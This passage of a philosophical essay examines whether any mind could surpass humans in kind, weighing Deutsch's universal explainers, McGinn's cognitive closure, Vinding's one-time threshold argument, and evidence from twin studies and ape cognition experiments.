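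This fits Deutsch's answer. He accepts that some people with brain damage can't do what an ape can, but he told Patel that if 24 percent of the population can't read a driving licence, the cause is definitely software. He also said that wanting to learn may not be enough, because a person's existing ideas have to be ready for the new ones. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much more than English before they could study quantum computing. Some of Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate to a very foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

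Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do worse on tests and take jobs with lower pay. Deutsch said that calling some jobs cognitively demanding assumes the answer. If our culture required fluent Mandarin for most good jobs, Hall would end up with a low-level job, and someone might conclude that his brain was at fault.

Mandarin is an easy case for Deutsch, because nearly every child who grows up among Mandarin speakers learns it. Reading is similar, because most people in most countries once couldn't read, and schools changed that within a few generations. No society has taught quantum computing to nearly everybody, so the evidence from languages and reading doesn't show whether everyone with a healthy brain could learn it.

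Patel's other evidence came from identical twins who grew up in different families. He said the correlation between their IQ scores is 0.8, about the same as when one person takes the test on two different days. At that correlation, if one twin scores 130, the best guess for the other is 124, and it will typically be off by about 9 points. The best-known study, which Thomas Bouchard led in Minnesota, found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but from only about fifty pairs. Patel also mentioned a correlation of 0.3 between IQ and skull size, which would account for about 9 percent of the variation in scores.

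Deutsch replied that researchers can't control for everything. Perhaps IQ is determined by how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and perhaps adults respond unknowingly to something about the child's appearance. Identical twins look alike, so they would get similar treatment in different homes. Patel objected that nobody has identified this trait. To produce a correlation of 0.8, strangers in different households would also have to react to the twins' appearance in nearly the same way, and their reactions would have to matter more than the schools, the parents' education and everything else that differed between the homes. Until somebody says what the trait is, the explanation is easy to vary, like Deutsch's suggestion that cats learned to open doors from their ancestors' life in the undergrowth.

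Deutsch gave Patel another, better reply, which was that software can be genetic too and that being there from the beginning doesn't make it immutable. Phenylketonuria, a rare inherited condition, shows that genetic effects in general needn't be immutable. Children with it become severely disabled on an ordinary diet but develop more or less normally if they start a special diet soon after birth. Adoption agencies also tend to place children in fairly stable homes, so we can't learn much from twin studies about the effects of very different upbringings.

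An IQ test also gives everyone the same questions and only an hour or two to answer them, so it measures ability within limited time and memory. Even if genes explained every difference in scores, two people with scores of 85 and 130 might still be able to understand the same things given enough time. But the lower scorer might need eighty years to learn what the higher scorer could learn in four, which is longer than anyone could realistically spend on a degree.

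## Are some truths closed to human minds?

A person who would need eighty years to learn what others learn in four still differs from them only in degree. Deutsch would be wrong about universal explainers if people could never grasp some truth, however many years they had. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that one such truth is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that a natural explanation exists, but he thinks people will never understand it.

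McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if M's ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of P or an understanding of T. He presumes that a monkey's mind is closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are still real. He calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some kinds of mind could and others couldn't. Only relative closure would make another mind superior to ours in kind.

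Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that McGinn's claim requires an obstacle that lies in the mind, holds in principle, and is complete. Galaxies beyond the edge of the visible universe don't qualify, because no creature in our part of space could observe them, whatever kind of mind it had. Nor do things that people will never know only because nobody has the time or money to look into them.

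### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn calls the property of the brain that explains consciousness P, and considers two ways people could come to know it. The first is introspection, which acquaints people with pain but doesn't show how pain depends on neurons. The second is studying the brain with the senses, which present things as laid out in space. McGinn can't think of anything a person might see in a brain that would make it clear why the brain is conscious, just as he can't think of anything visible in a rock that would show that the rock is conscious.

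Scientists also have concepts of things that nobody can perceive. McGinn thinks scientists form these concepts by extending what they do perceive, as when they conceive of a molecule as a very small object, but that extending what we see in a brain would give us only more things of the same sort. He adds that physical properties are always enough to explain physical data about the brain, so nobody would have a reason to introduce P.

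McGinn thinks greater intelligence wouldn't help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be unable to explain consciousness if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He suspects that the explanation is simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before speech. To find it, a mind might have to think about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on the senses. So his conclusion contradicts Deutsch but doesn't give much support to the comparison with apes, because the obstacle is how we form concepts, not how intelligent we are.

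McGinn's argument has a gap, because he considers introspection and perception separately. Scientists often introduce a concept to explain why two kinds of data go together. When someone heats a sealed tank, the readings on a thermometer and a pressure gauge rise together, and the motion of molecules explains why, though neither instrument shows a molecule. Researchers could look in the same way for whatever explains why reports of pain accompany certain brain activity. McGinn could answer that thermometers, gauges and molecules are all in space and that pain doesn't seem to be. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that no concept could connect pain with brain activity.

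In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Daniel Dennett argued that such concepts already existed. McGinn had said that a concept linking brain and experience would have to belong neither to the surface of experience nor to the physical hardware. Dennett replied that this was an excellent description of the software level at which cognitive scientists work, and complained that McGinn hadn't looked at their research. Whether software explains why anything feels like something is still in dispute, but McGinn can't settle the matter without examining the concepts those scientists use.

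### The argument from evolution

McGinn drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not. He thinks people do science with a "science-forming faculty" that has limits, like any other biological endowment. Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), argued that any finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts which representations it can process, so there are bound to be thoughts "that we are unequipped to think". He called this epistemic boundedness and considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent.

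Rees makes the same case by comparing us with animals. Horgan quotes him in Scientific American as saying that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and that there could likewise be aspects of reality "beyond the capacity of our brains". Rees (2014) uses other primates and Euclidean geometry instead. Its title, *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, is the belief he wants scientists to give up. He expects us to reach the limits of our understanding with complex things, above all our own brains, before we reach them with the physics of space and time.

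These writers share an argument:

1. Every mind that evolved has limits on what it can understand.
2. Human minds evolved.
3. So there are things that human minds can't understand.

According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Chomsky regards it as a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that some truths are closed to human minds. Pinker argued for this in 1997 on the grounds that natural selection conserves resources, so it wouldn't have produced brainpower our ancestors didn't need. But something that evolves for one use can work for others, as the genetic code does.

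Fodor's version doesn't depend on evolution. He is right that every mind has some structure, but a structured system can still cover an unlimited domain, as place-value numerals cover the whole numbers. Those numerals leave out the square root of two, so Fodor could say that the structure of human thought must also exclude something. But he would be assuming that some things that have an explanation are beyond human thought, which is the point in dispute.

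The main evidence for premise 1 is that every other species has limits. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) appeals to evolution and to Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has happened in all of n cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a million species have had limits, the chance that the next one has none is about one in a million. This calculation treats humans as just another species, but no other species had writing or telescopes, and Deutsch and Rees disagree about whether that makes a difference. Someone who applied the rule to flight before 1783, when people first went up in a balloon, would have concluded that a wingless mammal as heavy as a man would almost certainly never leave the ground for long.

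In a Gizmodo article, Rees calls human self-awareness and language "a qualitative leap" that made science possible, but he still thinks that a unified theory of physics or a full understanding of consciousness might be beyond human brains. The two views are consistent, because abilities that make science possible need not be enough to understand everything.

### Minds with and without help

"Mind" in the argument could mean a brain on its own, or a person with books, instruments and colleagues. If it means a brain on its own, the conclusion is true but not very interesting. Dennett agrees that the brains we were born with probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone photosynthesis, without something to write on. People overcome this limit by doing much of the work outside their heads. Vlerick (2014) gave an early version of this reply in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive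 closure*.

Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that humans evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand space-time curvature. Human biology has barely changed since, yet physicists now use the theory of curved space-time to make satellite navigation work. The aliens were wrong because they inferred what a species could ever work out from what its members could do with their unaided brains.

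The story shows that the inference is unsafe, but it can't show that people have no limits. It covers only a subject that people mastered, and if there is a subject they will never master, nobody could have used it in the story.

Boudry and colleagues also put the burden of proof on anyone who calls something a permanent mystery. That person should show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring people closer to solving it. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims to know that one particular problem is closed. Rees says only that some things may be closed, so he doesn't have to meet it. By the same standard, Deutsch would have to show that some combination of tools will always be enough.

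### The monkey that isn't baffled

Dennett has another reply that doesn't depend on tools. A monkey can't understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, and it isn't baffled "even a little bit". People understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, and McGinn explains that question very well. Dennett therefore asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer.

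McGinn's own examples are imperfect. He mentions children who see a problem but can't formulate its solution, though they usually can when they are older. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It would notice that gas in a sealed container pushes harder when it gets hot, but it would never think of molecules. Such a mind is a coherent possibility, but nobody has found a creature that has one, so it isn't the real example Dennett asked for.

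Dennett also uses Chomsky's work on language against him. Chomsky and Fodor hold that people can parse infinitely many sentences. If they can understand them all, Dennett asks, can't they understand the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness? But being able to parse a sentence isn't enough to understand it. An English speaker can tell that "every blick is a fended dorp" is well formed and implies that every blick is a dorp, without knowing what it is about. To learn that, they would need the concepts, and whether people can acquire every concept is again the point in dispute. Fodor thought that people never acquire any, because all their concepts are innate. Dennett points out, with some amusement, that on this view Aristotle already had the concept of an aeroplane.

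The monkey example works better against McGinn than against Rees. If people can pose a question clearly, that is some reason to hope they can understand the answer. But the monkey is closed to electrons even though it has never wondered about them, and people may never have wondered about the things they are closed to. In an Aeon essay that the Santa Fe Institute excerpts, Wolpert similarly suspects that his dog can't imagine that the can its food comes in is made from processed rocks. In his paper he uses the example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't even conceive of a question, and wonders whether reality might require something as far beyond us as questions are beyond a paramecium.

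### Having a theory and making sense of it

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of switching between two meanings of "understanding". People have representational access to part of the world if they can produce an accurate theory of it. They have what the 2020 paper calls imaginative access if they can also grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn concludes that the true theory of consciousness is inaccessible, but much of his evidence is that the subject makes his head spin, which bears only on whether people can grasp the theory intuitively.

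People can have a theory of something without an intuition for it, as with the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. To get a cube from a square, you join the matching corners of two copies of the square. The two squares together have eight corners and eight edges, and the four joining lines bring the edges to twelve. A tesseract comes from two cubes in the same way, so we can be certain that it has 2 × 8 = 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges, even though we can't picture it.

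Quantum mechanics is the most important case. It predicts the results of experiments with extreme accuracy, yet Richard Feynman said nobody understands it. Horgan says physicists accepted it because it works, not because it makes sense, and that string theory, the leading candidate to succeed it, makes even less sense. He has asked physicists for decades what a string is, and none has given him a satisfactory answer. He predicts that the further science goes, the more confused people will be, and he calls Deutsch's hope of endless understanding delusional.

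Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful, because people's intuitions improve with practice. The idea that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed absurd, but students now accept it without much trouble. Experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation. If there is a limit, they expect each step to take more effort than the last, but no particular step to be impossible.

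Horgan's evidence is too weak to support his conclusion. Physicists may be unable to say what a string is because string theory is unfinished or false. He also doubts that an interpretation as unpopular as many-worlds can be an explanation. But continental drift explained the fit between Africa and South America even though few geologists found it compelling for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912.

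Still, Horgan's point is a problem for anyone who uses Boudry and Vlerick's distinction to defend Deutsch. If people had accurate theories that none of them could understand, they would have representational access to the world, but that would not satisfy Deutsch. He thinks the purpose of science is to explain, and a formula that nobody understands only predicts.

### A blind man's lectures on light

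Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held, and he lectured on Newton's optics. He could explain how a prism spreads white light into colours and why a rainbow is curved. McGinn would say that Saunderson was still closed to something, because a man born blind can't grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes this without argument.

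Even if McGinn is right that Saunderson lacked something, it isn't obvious that he lacked a truth. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a person who sees a colour for the first time gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining it, but no new information. On this view, Saunderson was like someone who knows all about bicycles but can't ride one. If Lewis is wrong, there was a truth that Saunderson could never grasp, and Deutsch's claim is false as it stands. But this kind of closure doesn't show that one mind is superior to another. Sighted people are equally closed to what a bat experiences when it echolocates, and bats, if they have experiences, are closed to ours. A superintelligence with no human experiences would also be closed to things that every toddler knows.

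McGinn uses the bat to argue that we can't have a general theory of consciousness. He reasons that such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces its experiences, so understanding it would let us grasp those experiences, which we can't do. Saunderson's lectures suggest how this argument might fail. He could use a theory that applied to red light, and say which rays bend least in a prism, without knowing what red looks like. A theory of consciousness might similarly identify a bat's experiences by the part they play in its life, and let us predict from its brain when it would have them. McGinn would answer that this leaves out what needed explaining. Vlerick and Boudry would answer that we would have a true theory and lack only an intuitive grasp of it.

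### A truth too long to read

A person who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about seven billion words in eighty years, so nobody could read a true statement of a trillion words even once. A list of the position of every grain of sand on a beach could easily be that long, though there would be nothing in it to understand. About 140 people could divide the list between them and together answer any question about it. One person with a longer life could do the same, so the limit is one of degree.

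A harder case would be a long statement whose parts each made sense only in light of all the others. Dividing it up wouldn't help, and neither would a longer life if the reader forgot the beginning before reaching the end. Notes would help the reader remember the parts but perhaps not see how they fit together. Boudry and colleagues would say that a community can understand what no member does, and they point out that probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. Anyone who says this is siding with those who say that the whole Chinese room understands Chinese. Each physicist on the Higgs experiments does understand a part, unlike the man in the room, but a statement that can't be divided has no parts that people could understand separately.

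People usually deal with long statements by finding shorter ones, but an example from Rees seems to show the limits of this. The calculation starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds a fixed number c. If c is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on without limit. If c is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0 forever. The Mandelbrot set contains every c for which the results stay within bounds, where c can be a complex number, which has two coordinates and so marks a point on a plane. The rule takes one line, but nobody who had only the rule could visualise the endlessly intricate shape it produces. This supports Rees's view that computing something isn't the same as comprehending it, but only for unaided minds. Once computers had drawn the set, people could look at it, and mathematicians soon proved that it is all in one piece, which isn't obvious from the rule or the picture.

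### What could count as evidence?

Nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't think, and this would be true whether or not such thoughts existed. The lack of examples has a probability of one either way, so it doesn't change the odds, though defenders of human universality sometimes treat it as a point in their favour. Wolpert reaches a similar position in his paper, concluding that we can't prove either that human thought has such limits or that it doesn't.

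The lack of an example doesn't show that no such truths exist, either. Wolpert stresses that human language and mathematics consist of finite strings of symbols. All such strings can be put in a numbered list, from the shortest up, and Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every real number. So whatever language people use, some numbers have no description in it, and nobody can name one of them in that language. We can therefore know that something is out of reach without grasping the thing itself. This limit doesn't help us rank minds, since it applies to any mind that works with finite strings, including an AI. To get a similar proof about human understanding, we would need a theory of which thoughts a human mind can form, and nobody has one.

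McGinn tries to supply part of such a theory, and Boudry and colleagues think this makes his position paradoxical. To know that consciousness is closed to us, he would have to know a lot about consciousness, about the human mind, and about why the mind can't understand consciousness. They consider the philosopher Uriah Kriegel more consistent, because he holds that we also don't know why consciousness mystifies us. The charge isn't conclusive, since Cantor's proof shows that one can know enough about a thing to know that it is out of reach. But McGinn would need an argument as strong as a proof, and he relies heavily on what he can't imagine.

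Another mind could give us better evidence. Suppose a blind man has ten red balls and ten green ones that feel the same, each with its colour written in Braille on a slip hidden inside so that he can check it later. He shuffles them and asks a friend to sort them by colour. The chance of sorting them all correctly by luck is 1 in 184,756, so if she succeeds, he knows that she detects something he doesn't. Wolpert suggests asking our successors, who could demonstrate their abilities to us similarly. But the blind man could also buy a sensor that speaks the names of colours and sort the balls himself. To show that something was closed to people, our successors would have to show that no instrument or amount of teaching would ever help.

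A growing record of failure is evidence that a problem is closed to human minds, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the problem would be if it were open. Suppose someone thinks the problem of consciousness is equally likely to be open or closed, and that if it is open, people have a 1 percent chance of solving it each year. A century without success should raise their probability that it is closed from 50 to about 73 percent. If they think the yearly chance is only one in ten thousand, a century without success should raise it to about 50.2 percent.

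## Language and cumulative culture as a step that happens only once

The threshold argument doesn't depend on whether some truths are closed to people. Vinding claims only that nothing can repeat the lead that humans have over apes, and he begins with what that lead consists of. Vinding grants that human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and that people do better at many tasks. But he thinks the differences that matter most are that people can learn language, are keen to learn from each other, and cooperate closely within their groups. In his view, these traits made symbolic language and cumulative technology possible. His reasoning comes down to this:

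1. The human lead over apes rests on symbolic language and cumulative technology.
2. Each was a step from none to some.
3. A step from none to some can happen only once.
4. So no later mind can open a gap over humans like the one between humans and apes.

Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so Vinding thinks a later mind could at best predict them slightly better. Biologists have worked out that life evolved by natural selection, and nobody else can be the first to discover that. Chimpanzees get all their energy from the food they digest, while people use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year from other sources. A later species could use more energy from such sources, but it couldn't be the first to use them.

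The argument allows for very capable machines. The novelist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes in support, says in Dvorsky and Naam's interview *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity* that he completely believes people could build machines smarter than humans, but he doesn't think the result would deserve the word "singularity".

Step 3 is true almost by definition. The disputes are about whether steps 1 and 2 correctly describe how apes and humans differ, and whether step 4 follows.

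### Goldfish and general language

Hanson's remark about goldfish was a reply to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought people would understand what came next about as well as goldfish understand us.

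In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Hanson doubted that minds form a ranking in which each mind is baffled by those well above it. He thought general language was arguably the most important recent step in evolution, and may have grown out of the need to track who said what about whom in large tribes. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and those that can express only a few.

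Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, which gives them three messages. A language with twenty names and ten verbs has 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 sentences like "Anna fed Ben". If three more verbs let a speaker put a phrase like "Carl thinks that" in front of any sentence, there are 60 such phrases and 240,000 longer sentences. Adding two phrases makes 14.4 million, and the grammar sets no limit on how many a speaker can add. A later species could have longer sentences than ours, but it couldn't repeat the step from a fixed list of messages to an unlimited one, because we have already taken it.

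An unlimited grammar doesn't by itself give its speakers new concepts. Hanson granted that understanding the most competitive new minds might take concepts nobody has developed yet. But he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop those concepts or learn them from an explanation, and he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years. He also wrote that some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. This example is less convincing, because a program that stores statements and draws inferences from them by rule may understand no more than the man in the Chinese room.

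Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman creature would be no smarter than a person but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition, just as people already depend on mental work they aren't aware of. We could talk to such a creature as an equal, though it might be no better than Ramanujan at explaining where its best ideas came from.

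The same year, on a mailing list, Hanson (1998) complained in *Incomprehensible Minds* that the idea of an incomprehensible superintelligence implies a terrible failure of the sciences of mind. They would have missed all the important concepts, even though older researchers grumble that each new generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This reinvention is some evidence that researchers have found most of the concepts that humans can find. It is not evidence about concepts beyond human reach, because every researcher who has studied minds so far has had a human one.

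Naam puts the threshold at the origin of symbolic reasoning. He thinks that *Homo sapiens* before that point could not have understood our lives at all, whereas we can say a lot about the world ten million years from now. He imagines a computer that uses a star's entire energy output, and points out that known physics limits how much it could compute and how fast it could exchange messages with others like it. If one surrounded the Sun and another the nearest star, a message and its reply would take more than eight years. The American Interest's book review *Symbolic Animals* (2012) likewise calls the transition to symbolic cognition the "real non-linearity", and sees no reason to expect another one just because computers become more complex.

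### Toddlers and apes

If the human lead rests on language and culture rather than general brainpower, young children should beat apes at learning from others before they beat them at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two plates held more, or choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as following a person's gaze. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The children copied her, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

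On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each succeeded about 68 percent of the time, and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and both kinds of ape about 35 percent. *The lemur baseline* calls a rival view, that larger brains allow faster learning and larger memories, the general intelligence hypothesis. A child of two and a half already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so on that view the children should have done better than the apes on both sets of tasks.

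The comparison wasn't quite even, because humans ran the tests and only the children were reading the gestures of their own species. A larger problem is that the tasks may be too easy to separate species whose abilities differ a lot. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four kinds of parrot. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on most tasks. Chimpanzees were better than macaques only at spatial problems and tool use, although their brains are about six times as large. *The lemur baseline* found that lemurs, including mouse lemurs, whose brains weigh about two grams, did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but just as well on the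 social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens performed much like great apes on both kinds of task.

The tie between chimpanzees and children on physical tasks may mean only that those tasks need skills most primates have. Seed and Tomasello (2010) note that all primates do well on tests of whether they know a hidden object still exists, while researchers disagree about how well any of them understand causes. The children's lead on the social tasks is harder to dismiss, because the same battery clearly separated them from the apes on those tasks.

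The tie on physical tasks also doesn't last. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes did about equally well. By four the children were ahead, while the apes had stayed at the level of two-year-olds. A supporter of Vinding can say that two more years of talking and copying adults made the difference, and a supporter of the general intelligence hypothesis can say that the advantage of a bigger brain takes longer to appear. Raising children without language or culture would decide between these explanations, but it would be unethical.

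### Numbers on a screen

Vinding also says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The evidence comes mainly from a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa in Kyoto. They had taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the hardest version of the test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A young male called Ayumu was right about 80 percent of the time whether the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds or only 210. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40 percent at 210, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen.

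But Ayumu had far more practice than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result with trained students the following year. So the experiment shows that a chimpanzee can remember where five things were as well as a practised person can, but not that chimpanzees do better. It also tests only whether an animal can hold items in mind, not whether it can manipulate them. Vinding's argument works even if people have better memories than chimpanzees, as long as memory isn't what explains the gap.

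### A different kind of mind, or more of the same?

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind. They think animals can perceive relations such as "bigger than" or "same as", but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, people see that a key opening a lock is like a can opener opening a can, even though keys don't look like can openers.

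This supports Vinding's second step but not his first. Penn and his colleagues don't think that language explains the difference between humans and apes, partly because people who have lost almost all their grammar after a stroke can still reason about causes and about what others believe. If they are right, language and technology both result from a deeper ability, and that ability is the threshold to count.

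Experimenters test for this ability by showing an animal two identical shoes and letting it choose between two identical cups and a cup with a hat. The two cups are the right answer because, like the shoes, they are the same as each other. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported in 2011 that six of 29 baboons had learned to solve such problems after thousands of training trials. Penn and his colleagues had already argued that an animal can succeed at such tasks by noticing how uniform each pair looks, without thinking about relations.

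Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed the opposite view in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They think humans and other animals use the same basic mental processes, but humans can hold and process more information at once, which lets them learn more complicated rules. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment they ran with Stephen Ferrigno and Samuel Cheyette. Subjects learned to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, such as { ( ) }, and then saw new combinations. American adults, adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia, and children aged three to five all nested the new brackets without further help. Monkeys did so only after extra exposure.

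On this view, a difference of degree in mental capacity can produce a difference of kind in what a mind can understand. A chimpanzee with unlimited paper still can't learn physics, so paper seems to help only a mind that can already hold enough at once to use it. If so, the reviewer in The American Interest was wrong to think that more capacity alone can't have a non-linear effect, because it has had one before. That doesn't mean still more capacity would have another, since being able to use paper may be all that anyone needs.

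### None to some?

Some of the evidence on apes suggests that the step was less sudden than Vinding says. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave the bonobo Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many of them so unusual that he couldn't have heard them before, and he carried out 72 percent correctly. A two-year-old girl managed 66 percent. Kanzi's messages, which he made by pointing at symbols, stayed very short, while the girl went on to talk like everyone else.

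Apes also learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where wild orangutans are sociable, with ones from Borneo, where they live more alone. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, even though both groups lived in similar conditions. *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007) concludes that culture makes individual chimpanzees and orangutans smarter. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball in it. In three months none of them worked it out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to do it over the next three months. So chimpanzees can learn a skill from each other that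 they didn't invent on their own, which Vinding's "none" appears to rule out.

Chimpanzees don't seem to keep adding to their techniques. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast have found stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones.

A small difference in learning could decide whether culture accumulates. Suppose a hundred members of a species know a technique, and each shows it to four youngsters. If each youngster has a 20 percent chance of learning it, eighty will know it in the next generation and about one after twenty generations. If the chance is 30 percent, 120 will know it in the next generation and about 3,800 after twenty. Every invention dies out in the first species, while inventions can accumulate in the second. Someone comparing the two much later would find cumulative culture in one and none in the other, though the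 chance of learning differed by only ten percentage points.

This supports part of Vinding's argument. Inventions stop dying out when each person who knows a technique successfully teaches it to more than one other on average, and that happens only once. Raising the chance of learning from 30 to 90 percent would spread techniques much faster, but they were already spreading. However, this result also shows that a smooth change can produce a sharp threshold, and other quantities may have thresholds of their own.

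### Other steps that happened once

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because different steps may remain after one that can't be repeated. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry list eight major changes in how living things store and pass on information. These include the origins of the genetic code, complex cells, sexual reproduction and multicellular animals, and the eighth is language. Each was a step from none to some, and the first seven didn't prevent the next one.

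In an online conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) disagreed about what such thresholds imply for AI. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that a sharp change in culture explained part of the human rise, and that nothing like it would happen when people trained AI. Yudkowsky answered that if human history contained a threshold, AI's history would probably contain some strange ones too, and that AI's history looks simple only because nobody knows it yet. Ngo replied that people would fill in for whatever AIs couldn't do, which would smooth the thresholds out, and that culture had been a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. His reply is about how suddenly AI would change the world. It doesn't exclude a step that people couldn't take themselves, and only a step like that would put a mind above ours in kind.

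People have also taken large steps since they acquired language. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How did human civilization get off the ground*, humans spent most of the last 300,000 years in small bands that struggled to accumulate knowledge by word of mouth, and there is no agreement about what changed some 10,000 years ago. Writing followed about 5,000 years later, and then printing and organised science. A society can go from no writing to some writing only once, but it can still take later steps such as printing.

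Vinding accepts much of this. He says that the great leap came between early and modern humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans, and that it came from culture as much as from biology. Early humans presumably could have learned modern science if someone had taught them. Genetics offers some support for this. The ancestors of the San people of southern Africa began to separate from those of other living people more than 200,000 years ago, though the groups have mixed since. Children from every living population learn to speak and can learn to read, so the ability is probably older than the separation.

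But then the leap from no physics to modern physics is not a gap in kind. It is like the gap between us and the person of 1517 who has never heard of an air conditioner, only larger. The gap in kind lies between apes and those early humans, who had no physics either. Vinding's most striking examples, such as the discovery of evolution and the growth of energy use, come from the part of the story in which nobody's brain changed much. (Naam seems to disagree with him here, since he thinks people from before symbolic reasoning couldn't have understood our lives. That depends on whether they lacked the ability or only the teachers.)

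Energy use also shows that the first step isn't always the largest. A group of *Homo erectus* with a campfire had already gone from using no outside energy to using a few thousand watts. Humanity now uses about 19 trillion watts, so almost all of the difference in energy use between apes and us came after the first fire. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses. A civilisation that used even a small part of the Sun's output could be much further ahead of us than we are of the people around the campfire, without having taken any step that Vinding counts.

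Small improvements in accuracy can also come with large changes in understanding. The physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that physicists would have to look for future discoveries in the sixth decimal place. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by an amount that would take three million years to add up to one full turn. Einstein's general relativity corrected that error in 1915 and also gave people a new account of what gravity is. This fits Deutsch's view, because Einstein could teach the theory to others, but it counts against the idea that later physics can only refine the physics we have.

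Yudkowsky thinks that science may be an ability that humans only just have. A species that acquires an ability gradually will start using it when its cleverest members can barely manage it. In the conversation with Ngo, he guessed that if only the least able tenth of humanity had existed, they might have taken a very long time to invent science, or never done so. Yudkowsky admitted it isn't obvious whether less able people could have invented it with more time.

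### Why would the last step be ours?

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky pictures all human minds as a tiny dot in a huge space of possible minds. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, after about 99.8 percent of the history of life had passed. Anyone who thinks there is exactly one threshold has to explain why our ancestors crossed it in the short time since then. An ape couldn't have listed language among the things it lacked, and we might be just as unable to name whatever comes next.

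Part of this apparent coincidence is a selection effect. Only a species with language can ask whether there are thresholds beyond language, so the first to ask will have crossed that threshold recently. It will look back on one recent step whether language is the last threshold or there are five more, so our own position is no evidence either way.

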